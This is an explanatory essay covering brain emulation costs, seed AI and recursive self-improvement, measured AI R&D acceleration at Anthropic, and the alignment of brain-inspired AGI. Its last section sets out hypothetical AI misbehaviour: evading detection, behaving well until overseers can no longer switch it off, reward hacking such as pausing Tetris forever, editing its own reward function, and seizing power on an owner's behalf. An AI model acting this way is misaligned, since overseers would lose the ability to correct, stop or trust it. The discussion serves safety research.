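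Slow changes in synapses are especially hard to measure because the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't follow the same synapse from one day to the next as an animal learns. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to test, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

Most existing models avoid the problem by keeping their synapses fixed. djbinder thinks such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes before its inability to form memories showed. A model with slightly wrong rules for change might last longer but gradually become less like the person scanned, much as long-term use of some drugs changes people's moods and memories. Antidepressants and sedatives alter learning or emotion by changing brain chemistry, yet patients who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This suggests that moment-to-moment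 thinking tolerates damage better than long-term learning tolerates altered chemistry, but the comparison is weak evidence because a drug acts on the whole brain, whereas an injury is usually local.

Researchers could look for the missing rules by growing neurons of many types, giving each a known pattern of stimulation, and then preserving it to see what had changed. Each measurement would capture one neuron at one moment. djbinder estimates that a million measurements would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Programmers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse, but at present that would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so researchers might be able to use the same rules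 for every brain once they had found them.

Eth is more pessimistic about what dead tissue can reveal. He argues that emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes that can record inside cells in a living brain, because much of the brain's information processing happens there, at the scale of nanometres. The worm supports his general point that structure alone leaves too much undetermined, but it doesn't show that anyone would have to record inside the particular brain being copied. If neurons of the same type follow the same rules, experiments on cultured cells and small animals could supply those rules, and a scan with enough chemical detail would show each neuron's type. Eth's probes would be needed if neurons that look identical in a chemically labelled scan behaved differently.

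### Progress from worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | Single circuits, or predictions from recordings |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | About 127,400 neurons, without a body |
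| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

Zhao and colleagues built BAAIWorm, which connects a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body's movement changes what the worm senses, which affects its neurons. The simulated worm crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its neurons have 14 types of ion channel, more detail than the minimum standard requires, but the team checked only five of the neurons against recordings from real cells. They also adjusted the strength of the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Many different combinations of strengths might have produced this resemblance, so it is weak evidence that the activity has the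 same causes in the model as in a real worm.

Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modelling the worms' biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend continued, extending the forecasts from about 20 time steps to 180 would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. The networks are simulations in the strict sense, since nothing in them corresponds to the worm's synapses.

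People working on the FlyWire project spent 33 person-years correcting a software-generated map of the fruit fly brain, which contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model of almost the whole brain. Each model neuron accumulates charge from its inputs, gradually leaks it, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the neurotransmitter each neuron is predicted to release determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

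Shiu's team had to fit only one number, the effect of a single synapse. They chose it so that strong activity in the neurons that taste sugar would make a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then predicted the effects of activating or silencing other neurons involved in feeding and in grooming the antennae, and compared these predictions with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. This is the best evidence so far that wiring can explain much about behaviour. However, feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, with fairly direct paths from sensation to movement. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them and its synapses never change, so it could not represent changes in a fly's internal state, such as hunger, or anything the fly has learned.

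Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can observe activity in most of the brain. One team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours, at about one image a second, and trained a program to predict the activity. Its predictions were better over short periods than over long ones. The same team is mapping that fish's wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map within about a year. Few datasets combine activity and structure from one individual, and this one would do so for almost an entire vertebrate brain. One result already suggests that the combination will be useful. A model built from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one larva's brainstem correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

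The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and researchers have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of them. Their next target is 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the mouse brain. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully corrected the reconstructions of 104. Programmers have run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, at about 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. This shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but its wiring was not based on a human connectome, because none exists.

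In 2026, djbinder called BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. By the 2025 criteria it isn't an emulation, because it includes only 45% of the worm's neurons. Shiu's fly model comes closer, with 91% to 98% of the neurons, depending on how many a fly brain has. That passes the 90% threshold but might fail the 95% one. The model uses point neurons, real wiring and a realistic timescale. It is weakest on cell types, because it mostly distinguishes neurons only by whether they excite or inhibit others. It is at best a borderline case of a minimal emulation. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 review with four others, has tested the model's behaviour mainly in two well-studied circuits.

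Realistic movement is a poor test of whether a virtual animal emulates a brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fly that walks and flies much like a real one, but it is controlled by an ordinary neural network trained on recordings of flies, with none of a fly's neural wiring. Anyone claiming an emulation needs to show that a model of the animal's brain produces the movements.

### The cost of running one human emulation

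djbinder estimated how many computer chips one emulated person would need, starting from a model in the 2025 review that divides each neuron into five parts and updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each of the 170 trillion synapses takes 80,000 arithmetic operations per second, and each of the 86 billion neurons takes 3.45 million. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98% of it for the synapses. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 67 × 10¹² suitable operations per second. It has faster circuits for the dense calculations in language models, but these don't suit the brain's sparse and irregular connections. The number of chips is therefore:

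1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 209,000

Most of this calculation would be wasted, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second and its synapses do little in between. A program could instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations per spike. Memory then becomes the main limit, because the program has to keep every synapse's strength, connections and recent history in memory even when the synapse is idle. This takes 3 to 5 petabytes.

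Djbinder concludes that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. This range depends on compression. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so an uncompressed model of 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. To get down to 10,000, programmers would have to store many of the numbers less precisely and delete most of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after such deletions. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so the uncompressed model would need only about 10,000 to 17,000 of those chips, though each would cost more to rent.

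At $2 an hour for each H100, djbinder's central figure of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, and 62,500 chips would cost $125,000. The emulation could think up to about five times as fast as a person. Going faster is difficult because every chip has to finish one time step and exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, and the neurons' calculations alone take about 11 microseconds. At that speed, an hour of human thought would cost at least $8,000, or 40 times what djbinder assumes a senior professional earns in an hour.

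These figures are rough. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices and helped to produce the estimates in them. The starting figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ is more reliable because it comes from the data behind the 2025 review. All the estimates assume that an emulation only needs to model electrical activity and fairly simple synapses. If it also had to track the chemistry inside each cell, the requirements could be far higher.

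### How soon an emulation could arrive

Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 review, published his own estimates in an accompanying article that djbinder quotes. If researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion. The first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which at the late end is close to 2100. Djbinder suspects that even then Schons has in mind a generic brain with fixed synapses, which could not learn and would not be a copy of a particular person.

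More capable AI would speed up some of the work, such as tracing neurons, but growing cells and preparing tissue would still take time. Djbinder estimates that even if human-level AI arrived first, it would need 3 to 12 months to find the rules for how neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test them on a mouse and another 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. These steps have to happen largely in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong.

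This evidence supports the claim that a brain-inspired architecture would arrive before an emulation. Researchers now seem likely to map the brain's wiring well before they work out its learning rules, which would give neuroscientists years to look for usable designs in the maps. Hanson's bet that brain cells will prove simple to model also looks more likely to hold for how the cells respond over milliseconds than for how they change over days. The rules for those changes are close to what designers of a brain-inspired AI most want to know. If researchers found them, designers could start building a learning system at once, while an emulation team would still need to scan a human brain.

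## How seed AI would improve itself and what has been measured

Seed AI needs an initial program that understands some of its own design, and improvements that make further improvements easier to find. It could be built without a brain scan or a theory of how brains learn. For most of the idea's history, there was little to measure. In 2026, AI companies published figures on how much their models help build the next ones, and outside researchers began to check those figures.

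### Yudkowsky's original proposal

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is mostly about the intelligence a program would need before it could begin to improve itself. It divides that intelligence into five levels, each built on the one below, and illustrates some of them with the example of picturing a triangular light bulb.

| Level | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
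| Code | Routines and data structures, the counterpart of neurons | Neurons fire |
| Sensory modalities | Systems that detect features such as edges and can also produce mental images | The visual system draws a bulb |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from experience | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | The bulb becomes a glass pyramid with smooth edges |
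| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that solve a problem | Someone plans how to manufacture it |

Yudkowsky blamed many failures in AI on programmers who skipped the lower levels. He imagined a team that didn't know how a processor adds two numbers bit by bit, and so tried to store every sum as a separate fact. For 32-bit numbers, the list would need about 18 billion billion entries. He thought programs that represented a hamburger as only a label linked to other labels had a similar problem.

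He saw seed AI as compatible with modular design. He described intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts, each specialised for an internal job, and compared them to organs because removing a person's heart kills them rather than making them slightly less efficient. He based this partly on the work of Cosmides and Tooby, who also argue for innate mental modules, and he criticised AI researchers for seeking a single principle behind intelligence. But he thought evolution was "a dangerous template", so the parts of a seed AI didn't have to match the brain's.

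Training seems to have given Claude, a language model, something like a workspace that nobody designed. Yudkowsky may therefore have been wrong that programmers would have to plan such an organisation, though he may have been right that intelligence needs one.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have several advantages in redesigning itself. Programmers could give it a sense for code comparable to human vision, which might let it program better than people before it matched them in other ways. It could observe its own low-level processes, whereas people can't watch their hippocampus store a memory. It could carry out simple steps far faster than neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second. It could make several changes at once that would only help together, which evolution can hardly ever do. It could also incorporate new hardware. Over five million years, the prefrontal cortex of our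 ancestors grew about sixfold relative to what is normal for primates. Yudkowsky calculated that computer chips, then doubling in power every 18 months, would improve sixfold in 3.9 years.

Current AI systems have some of these advantages. They program well, and developers keep giving them more chips. But most of a language model's ability is in its numerical weights, and the model has no special insight into what those weights do. An agent can read and edit its harness, the program around the model, much more easily than it can redesign the model itself.

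Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to improve slowly at first. It could improve only small parts of itself, using measures of success that its programmers supplied, and the programmers would still make nearly all the important advances. He distinguished this early period from "strong" self-improvement, in which gains make the improver more intelligent. In his terms, human culture is only "weakly" self-improving, because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge but their brains stay much the same. He therefore warned against using the history of culture to predict how fast a seed AI would improve.

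### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 technical report *Gödel Machines* describes a rigorous form of self-improvement. A Gödel machine starts with a program that works on some task and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. Another part of the program, the proof searcher, looks for a proof that a particular rewrite would produce more expected utility than keeping the current code and searching further. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

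Most search methods can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Schmidhuber's summary of the Gödel machine in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) explains why it would avoid this. The machine would rewrite itself only after proving that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite, so by its own axioms every change it makes is the best available.

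This guarantee also makes the machine impractical. An engineer who wants to know whether a neural network would do better if it learned more slowly can train it both ways and compare the results. A Gödel machine would need axioms precise enough to derive how the network will perform on data that nobody has collected yet. Even when a proof exists, finding it could take far too long. If each step of a proof could be any of ten statements, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs with 100 steps. The machine would also miss any improvement that is real but unprovable. Engineers routinely adopt changes without proof, and many of them work, which casts doubt on Schmidhuber's claim that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find a useful one either.

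The axioms could also be wrong about the world, and a valid proof could then justify a harmful rewrite. Alignment research studies whether a more practical system would keep its original goals as it changed itself.

### How returns determine the pace

Neither proposal says how fast a self-improving system would grow. A simple equation shows what the answer depends on:

dI/dt = cIᵖ

Here I is the system's ability, c sets its initial rate of improvement, and p describes how that rate changes as ability grows. Two opposing effects determine p. A more able system does more research, say in proportion to Iᵃ. But the easy improvements run out, so each further gain might take Iᵇ times as much research as the first. The rate of improvement is then proportional to Iᵃ divided by Iᵇ, so p = a − b.

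The table shows three cases, with I = 1 at the start and c = 1 per year.

| p | Ability after 0.9 years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 10 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

When p is below 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is 2, the doublings come so quickly that ability would become infinite after one year. This is physically impossible, so p would have to fall at some point, but the system might be extremely capable by then. The first two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because after 0.9 years they differ by less than a fifth, which an imprecise measure of ability could easily hide.

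In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated how such growth would go on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would be unprecedented, because evolution had improved brains and brains had improved technology, but technology had never rebuilt the brain. He expected the AI's growth either to stall or to accelerate sharply, since steady exponential growth requires returns in a narrow range, close to p = 1 in the equation. He thought the returns would be high, partly because fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced people who could build cities and spacecraft. A single project might therefore get far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone could respond.

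Hanson doubted that a single program was the right thing to model. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster, but no inventor had taken over the economy, because people sold, copied and built on one another's inventions. He also expected a mind's abilities to depend on a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and technique, of which one project could produce only a few. An isolated program would therefore soon run out of improvements it could find by itself, which corresponds to a low p. Human-level AI could still make the economy as a whole grow much faster, but many companies would share the gains.

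They therefore disagreed about both the size of p and whose ability the variable I represents, and they had little direct evidence about either. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, written decades earlier, could modify its own rules of thumb, but Yudkowsky complained in his 2002 paper that other researchers had hardly reused its methods.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models made it practical to replace the Gödel machine's proof with a test. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, did this with a coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a harness written in ordinary code. Their system keeps an archive of agents and repeats three steps:

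1. It picks a parent from the archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants so far.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, and otherwise the system discards it.

The archive includes agents that score worse than their parents, because a change that looks unhelpful at first may make a later one possible. Zhang's team reported that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files, among other changes. The team used coding tests because rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

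However, the agents could not change the benchmarks, the language model's weights, how the archive worked or how the system chose parents. They were improving their harness, which can make a large difference, but their ability to write code came from the model.

Researchers have since made more of the process adjustable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes three of the resulting systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by estimating how well their descendants will do. For example, an agent that solves 35% of the problems but has descendants that solve 50% would be a better parent than one that solves 40% but has descendants that never do better. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a problem. Gödel Agent can alter its own code as it runs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a system called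 Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to make changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not.

These agents come closest to the original idea of a program that edits itself, but their results don't show whether returns are high enough for self-improvement to speed up. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it must level off even if the agent keeps getting better. A stronger test would hold computing power constant and measure whether later generations of agents find improvements faster than earlier ones. An agent also has little left to change once it has perfected its harness, as long as the underlying model stays the same.

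### AI that helps to build its successors

AI companies get better models by training new ones, and they now use their existing models for much of that work. Most of the figures on how much these models contribute come from the companies. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

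| What was measured | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Staff productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | About 12 times that without AI | Anthropic staff, in polls and interviews |
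| Progress of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Progress towards an "automated research intern" | Goal reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |

The share of code is easy to count but is a poor measure of who decided what to build. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported an index of the work that Claude leads, which comes closer to measuring that. However, people still supervise this work, and raters from outside Anthropic might judge some of the tasks differently.

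OpenAI defines its "intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI systems have improved quickly at research tasks where someone has already decided what a good answer looks like. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent is given the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But an agent can pass this test without choosing a worthwhile research question or interpreting an unexpected result.

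### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that a private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

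By November the public claim was out of date. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on well-specified tasks. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current models. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold by itself, though it calls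 that judgement uncertain.

METR's estimate of 1.9 rests largely on a capability index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

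The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from released models alone could reflect one sudden jump followed by progress at the usual rate. Adding three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October makes a sustained acceleration look much more likely.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they don't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old rate rather than 2 times.

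Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". METR's involvement makes the doubling more credible than if a company alone had claimed it, but the share due to AI is still an expert judgement based on mostly secret data.

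Staff estimates of a twelvefold gain in productivity are much weaker evidence. Anthropic's employees had earlier reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed interpreting that number to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to lose it and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely.

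A large speedup on some tasks can produce only a modest one overall. If AI does 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the other 45% takes as long as before, the total time falls from 100 units to about 50, so progress is about twice as fast. Even if AI finished its share instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that people's ability to review it has become the constraint.

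### A loop that runs through a company

In Yudkowsky's proposal, a program improves its own design and the improved version continues the work. At Anthropic, people decide which ideas to pursue, and Claude writes much of the code and helps with the experiments. The company uses the results to train another model on a large number of chips, and staff then start working with that model. Claude therefore helps to build a successor, whose weights come from a separate training run, rather than modifying itself.

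This arrangement does not fit neatly into Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Each new model makes the research team more capable, so the gains do improve the improver. But the people on the team learn no faster, and a better model can't instantly produce more chips. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who wants a legal limit on the speed of such development, wrote at the end of November that today's AI can't build its successor alone.

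The rate of progress can double even if the loop can't sustain its own acceleration. In the growth equation, a useful new tool could raise c once and leave p unchanged. Progress would then be faster, but it would keep speeding up only if each new model added more than the last.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break the self-improvement loop into links and consider the elasticity of each, which is the percentage change at one end that results from a 1% change at the other. If a 10% improvement in models makes the search for better algorithms 6% faster, and a 10% faster search makes the next model 5% better, the elasticities are 0.6 and 0.5, and their product is 0.3. An initial gain of 10% would then lead to a further gain of 3%, then 0.9%, and the total would approach about 14%. If the product were 1.2, successive gains would grow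 from 10% to 12% and then 14.4%.

In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues found that the real feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the numbers very loose in a note for METR (2026). They were least certain how much improvements in models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They also listed reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, and the possibility that models get better at AI research and its benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. They did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

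Their calculation predates METR's report on Anthropic, which found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months. That makes stronger feedback more plausible, but METR warned that it might have missed some bottlenecks, since its view of them changed during the study. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with something like the reproduction number of an epidemic. In that model, fast progress is not necessarily self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Repeated measurements of the same company would therefore be more informative than its speed at any one time, particularly if they tracked how much each new model contributed to the next.

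The evidence so far partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. As Yudkowsky expected, AI is becoming part of the process that improves AI, and gains at one company feed back into its own research. But this process also relies on chips, electricity, investment and published ideas from the wider economy, as Hanson would have predicted. Several companies are developing it at once, and no single program has pulled far ahead of the others.

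For now the loop mostly benefits language models, which adds to their lead over brain-inspired architectures. If Byrnes is right about the limits of language models, that lead would be less secure, because AI research would still depend on people for its most original steps.

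## Aligning a brain-inspired architecture

Aligning an AI means giving it the goals its designers intended. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that this would be harder for a partial copy of the brain than for a complete copy or for de novo AI, which is not based on the brain. Eth graphed this argument, plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain. The J-shaped curve falls from de novo AI to its lowest point at brain-inspired architectures, then rises to its highest point at whole-brain emulation.

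Eth gets this shape by adding two effects. The more a system resembles the brain, the messier it is and the harder it is for designers to choose its goals. But a system that resembles the brain very closely also contains human values, such as compassion, because the person scanned had them. A brain-inspired architecture would be messy but wouldn't resemble the brain closely enough to contain those values. The curve is based on reasoning about these two effects rather than on measurements, so it is only as reliable as the two premises.

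### Mess and missing motives

Whether a brain-inspired system would be messier than de novo AI depends on the kind of de novo AI. Eth noted in 2017 that safety researchers often pictured de novo AI as an abstract agent such as AIXI, whose goal is an explicit formula. The de novo systems developers later built are language models, which have no such formula and whose dispositions are spread across the same weights as their knowledge. The kind of brain-inspired system Byrnes describes would be tidier than a language model in one respect, because its reward function would be ordinary code in a known place.

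How messy a brain-inspired architecture would be also depends on how many innate modules the brain has, which is still disputed. A working copy of many specialised mechanisms would be complicated, whereas a design based on a few learning algorithms could be compact, though what it learned would still be hard to interpret. The first premise is therefore plausible when the comparison is with a transparent, hand-designed program, but weak when it is with a language model.

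The evidence for the second premise is better. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes considers MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board and video games through planning and reinforcement. He writes that if its reward function always returned zero, it would produce random moves forever and never start to fight for justice. He also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting, and expects humans to have similar groups. If particular circuits supply social motives, a system built without those circuits won't have those motives.

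However, builders could choose to include human motives. In Byrnes's account, motives come from the small steering subsystem, so a team could copy most of the brain and leave out compassion, or copy much less and keep it. Eth's horizontal axis combines similarity in learning with similarity in motives, although the two can vary separately. A de novo reinforcement learner would also start without human motives, so the second premise gives no reason to rank it above a brain-inspired one.

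### The reward function nobody knows how to write

Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-inspired AI to have a slot where builders can put any reward function they like. The learning algorithm would work with almost any of them. According to the Asterisk essay, a learning machine likewise "can learn almost anything", and the steering subsystem determines what it is asked to learn. Byrnes argues that most possible reward functions would produce an AI that is callously indifferent to people, and that nobody yet knows which ones would avoid this.

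Suppose two warehouses each install a robot with the same learning algorithm, senses and initial settings. The first robot earns 1 point for each parcel it loads. The second earns the same points but loses 3 whenever its built-in detector picks up a cry of pain. On the first day, each robot takes a short cut past a worker, knocks her arm, and loads two extra parcels in the time it saves. Both robots learn the same facts about the world, namely that the short cut is quicker and that people cry out when a robot hits them.

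The short cut brought the first robot a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 2 − 3 = −1, so their critics learn different values for it. If each critic starts with an estimate of 0 and corrects a tenth of its error each time, the estimates become 0.2 and −0.1 after one collision, and about 1.3 and −0.65 after ten identical ones. The first robot now favours the short cut, and the worker's cry has no effect on its plans, while the second robot goes round her.

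Even so, the second robot hasn't learned to care about her. Its critic has learned to mark down plans that end in an audible cry, so it might approve a plan that would injure her while a loud fan was running. Adding cameras and pressure sensors would let the programmers penalise more harms, but still only those they can detect. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that reward functions have this problem in general, because a penalty for bad behaviour is also a penalty for getting caught, and he expects a capable learner to end up avoiding detection.

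Outer misalignment, in Byrnes's terms, occurs when the reward function rewards the wrong thing. This has often happened in simpler systems, including a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Inner misalignment occurs when the reward function is right but the critic's predictions are wrong, which is most likely for a plan unlike anything the system has tried. In an AI that keeps learning, the reward function corrects most such mistakes as soon as the AI carries out the plan. Byrnes names two exceptions. Some actions, such as editing one's own reward function, are irreversible, so the correction comes too late. An agent may also avoid an experience because it would change its goals, just as some people refuse to try an addictive drug.

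Programmers deal with bad reward functions every day. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and then to fail abruptly. A good enough planner would treat its programmers' intervention as an obstacle, which it could avoid by behaving well until they could no longer stop it. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any future goal, a pattern that safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

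One possible solution is to build AI with no preferences about the future. Byrnes thinks such a system would achieve little, and that a less cautious company would soon overtake its makers. He hopes instead for a mixture of preferences like the one people have. An AI that wanted its owner to end up in control might lock her somewhere safe while it gathered power on her behalf, which it could not do if it wanted her to be in control at every moment. One of Byrnes's readers objects that an AI might not pass on some preferences of this sort. For example, an AI unwilling to commit murder itself might still build a successor that was willing. The reader agrees, though, that an AI would pass on a wish for someone to stay in control continuously.

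Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about finding a solution. Evolution was two steps away from human behaviour, because it produced drives that shaped what people want. AI designers would write the drives themselves and be only one step away. The human brain also shows that some reward functions can produce kind people. Byrnes guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and for following norms are equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code.

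### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes sees two broad strategies for filling the slot, which he compares in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026).

| | Controlled AGI | Social-instinct AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What designers decide | A specific goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe | A set of innate drives based on those behind human kindness |
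| Why they would trust the result | They know what the AI is trying to do | They know what process formed its goals |
| Precedent | None in nature | People, some of the time |
| Main gap in knowledge | How to attach a chosen goal to a model of the world that the AI learned for itself | How the human drives work |

Under the first strategy, designers might combine the reward function with tools for reading the AI's thoughts. In a deliberately crude example from Byrnes, the AI watches videos and receives a reward whenever it is attending to a happy character. The designers hope it will come to want people to be happy, but it might equally come to want videos of smiling actors, since the reward is the same for both.

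The second strategy avoids having to specify a goal, but the designers must accept whatever goals develop. They would probably not want to copy human drives exactly. Byrnes lists schadenfreude, rage and lust for power among those to leave out. He thinks the circuit behind schadenfreude and picking fights is separate from the one behind compassion for friends, so designers could turn the first down and the second up, perhaps beyond the human range. He warns that this would have side effects, and that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

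He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, because people are an example of the strategy working, but he wants researchers to pursue both. A controlled AI could have some social drives as a safeguard against unexpected behaviour. A social-instinct AI would still need tests and inspection tools while its makers corrected their mistakes.

### What researchers would have to discover about social drives

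According to *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, the aim is to identify the fairly simple input-output functions of the innate social circuits, and then explain how they lead, after a lifetime of learning, to moral thought and behaviour. Both tasks are difficult. An innate circuit for compassion can't contain the concept of a friend, because each person learns who their friends are, so it has to respond to something in the learned thought that evolution could predict. Researchers would need to know what that signal is, how the circuit tells a friend from an enemy, and why a friend's distress produces sympathy while an enemy's produces satisfaction.

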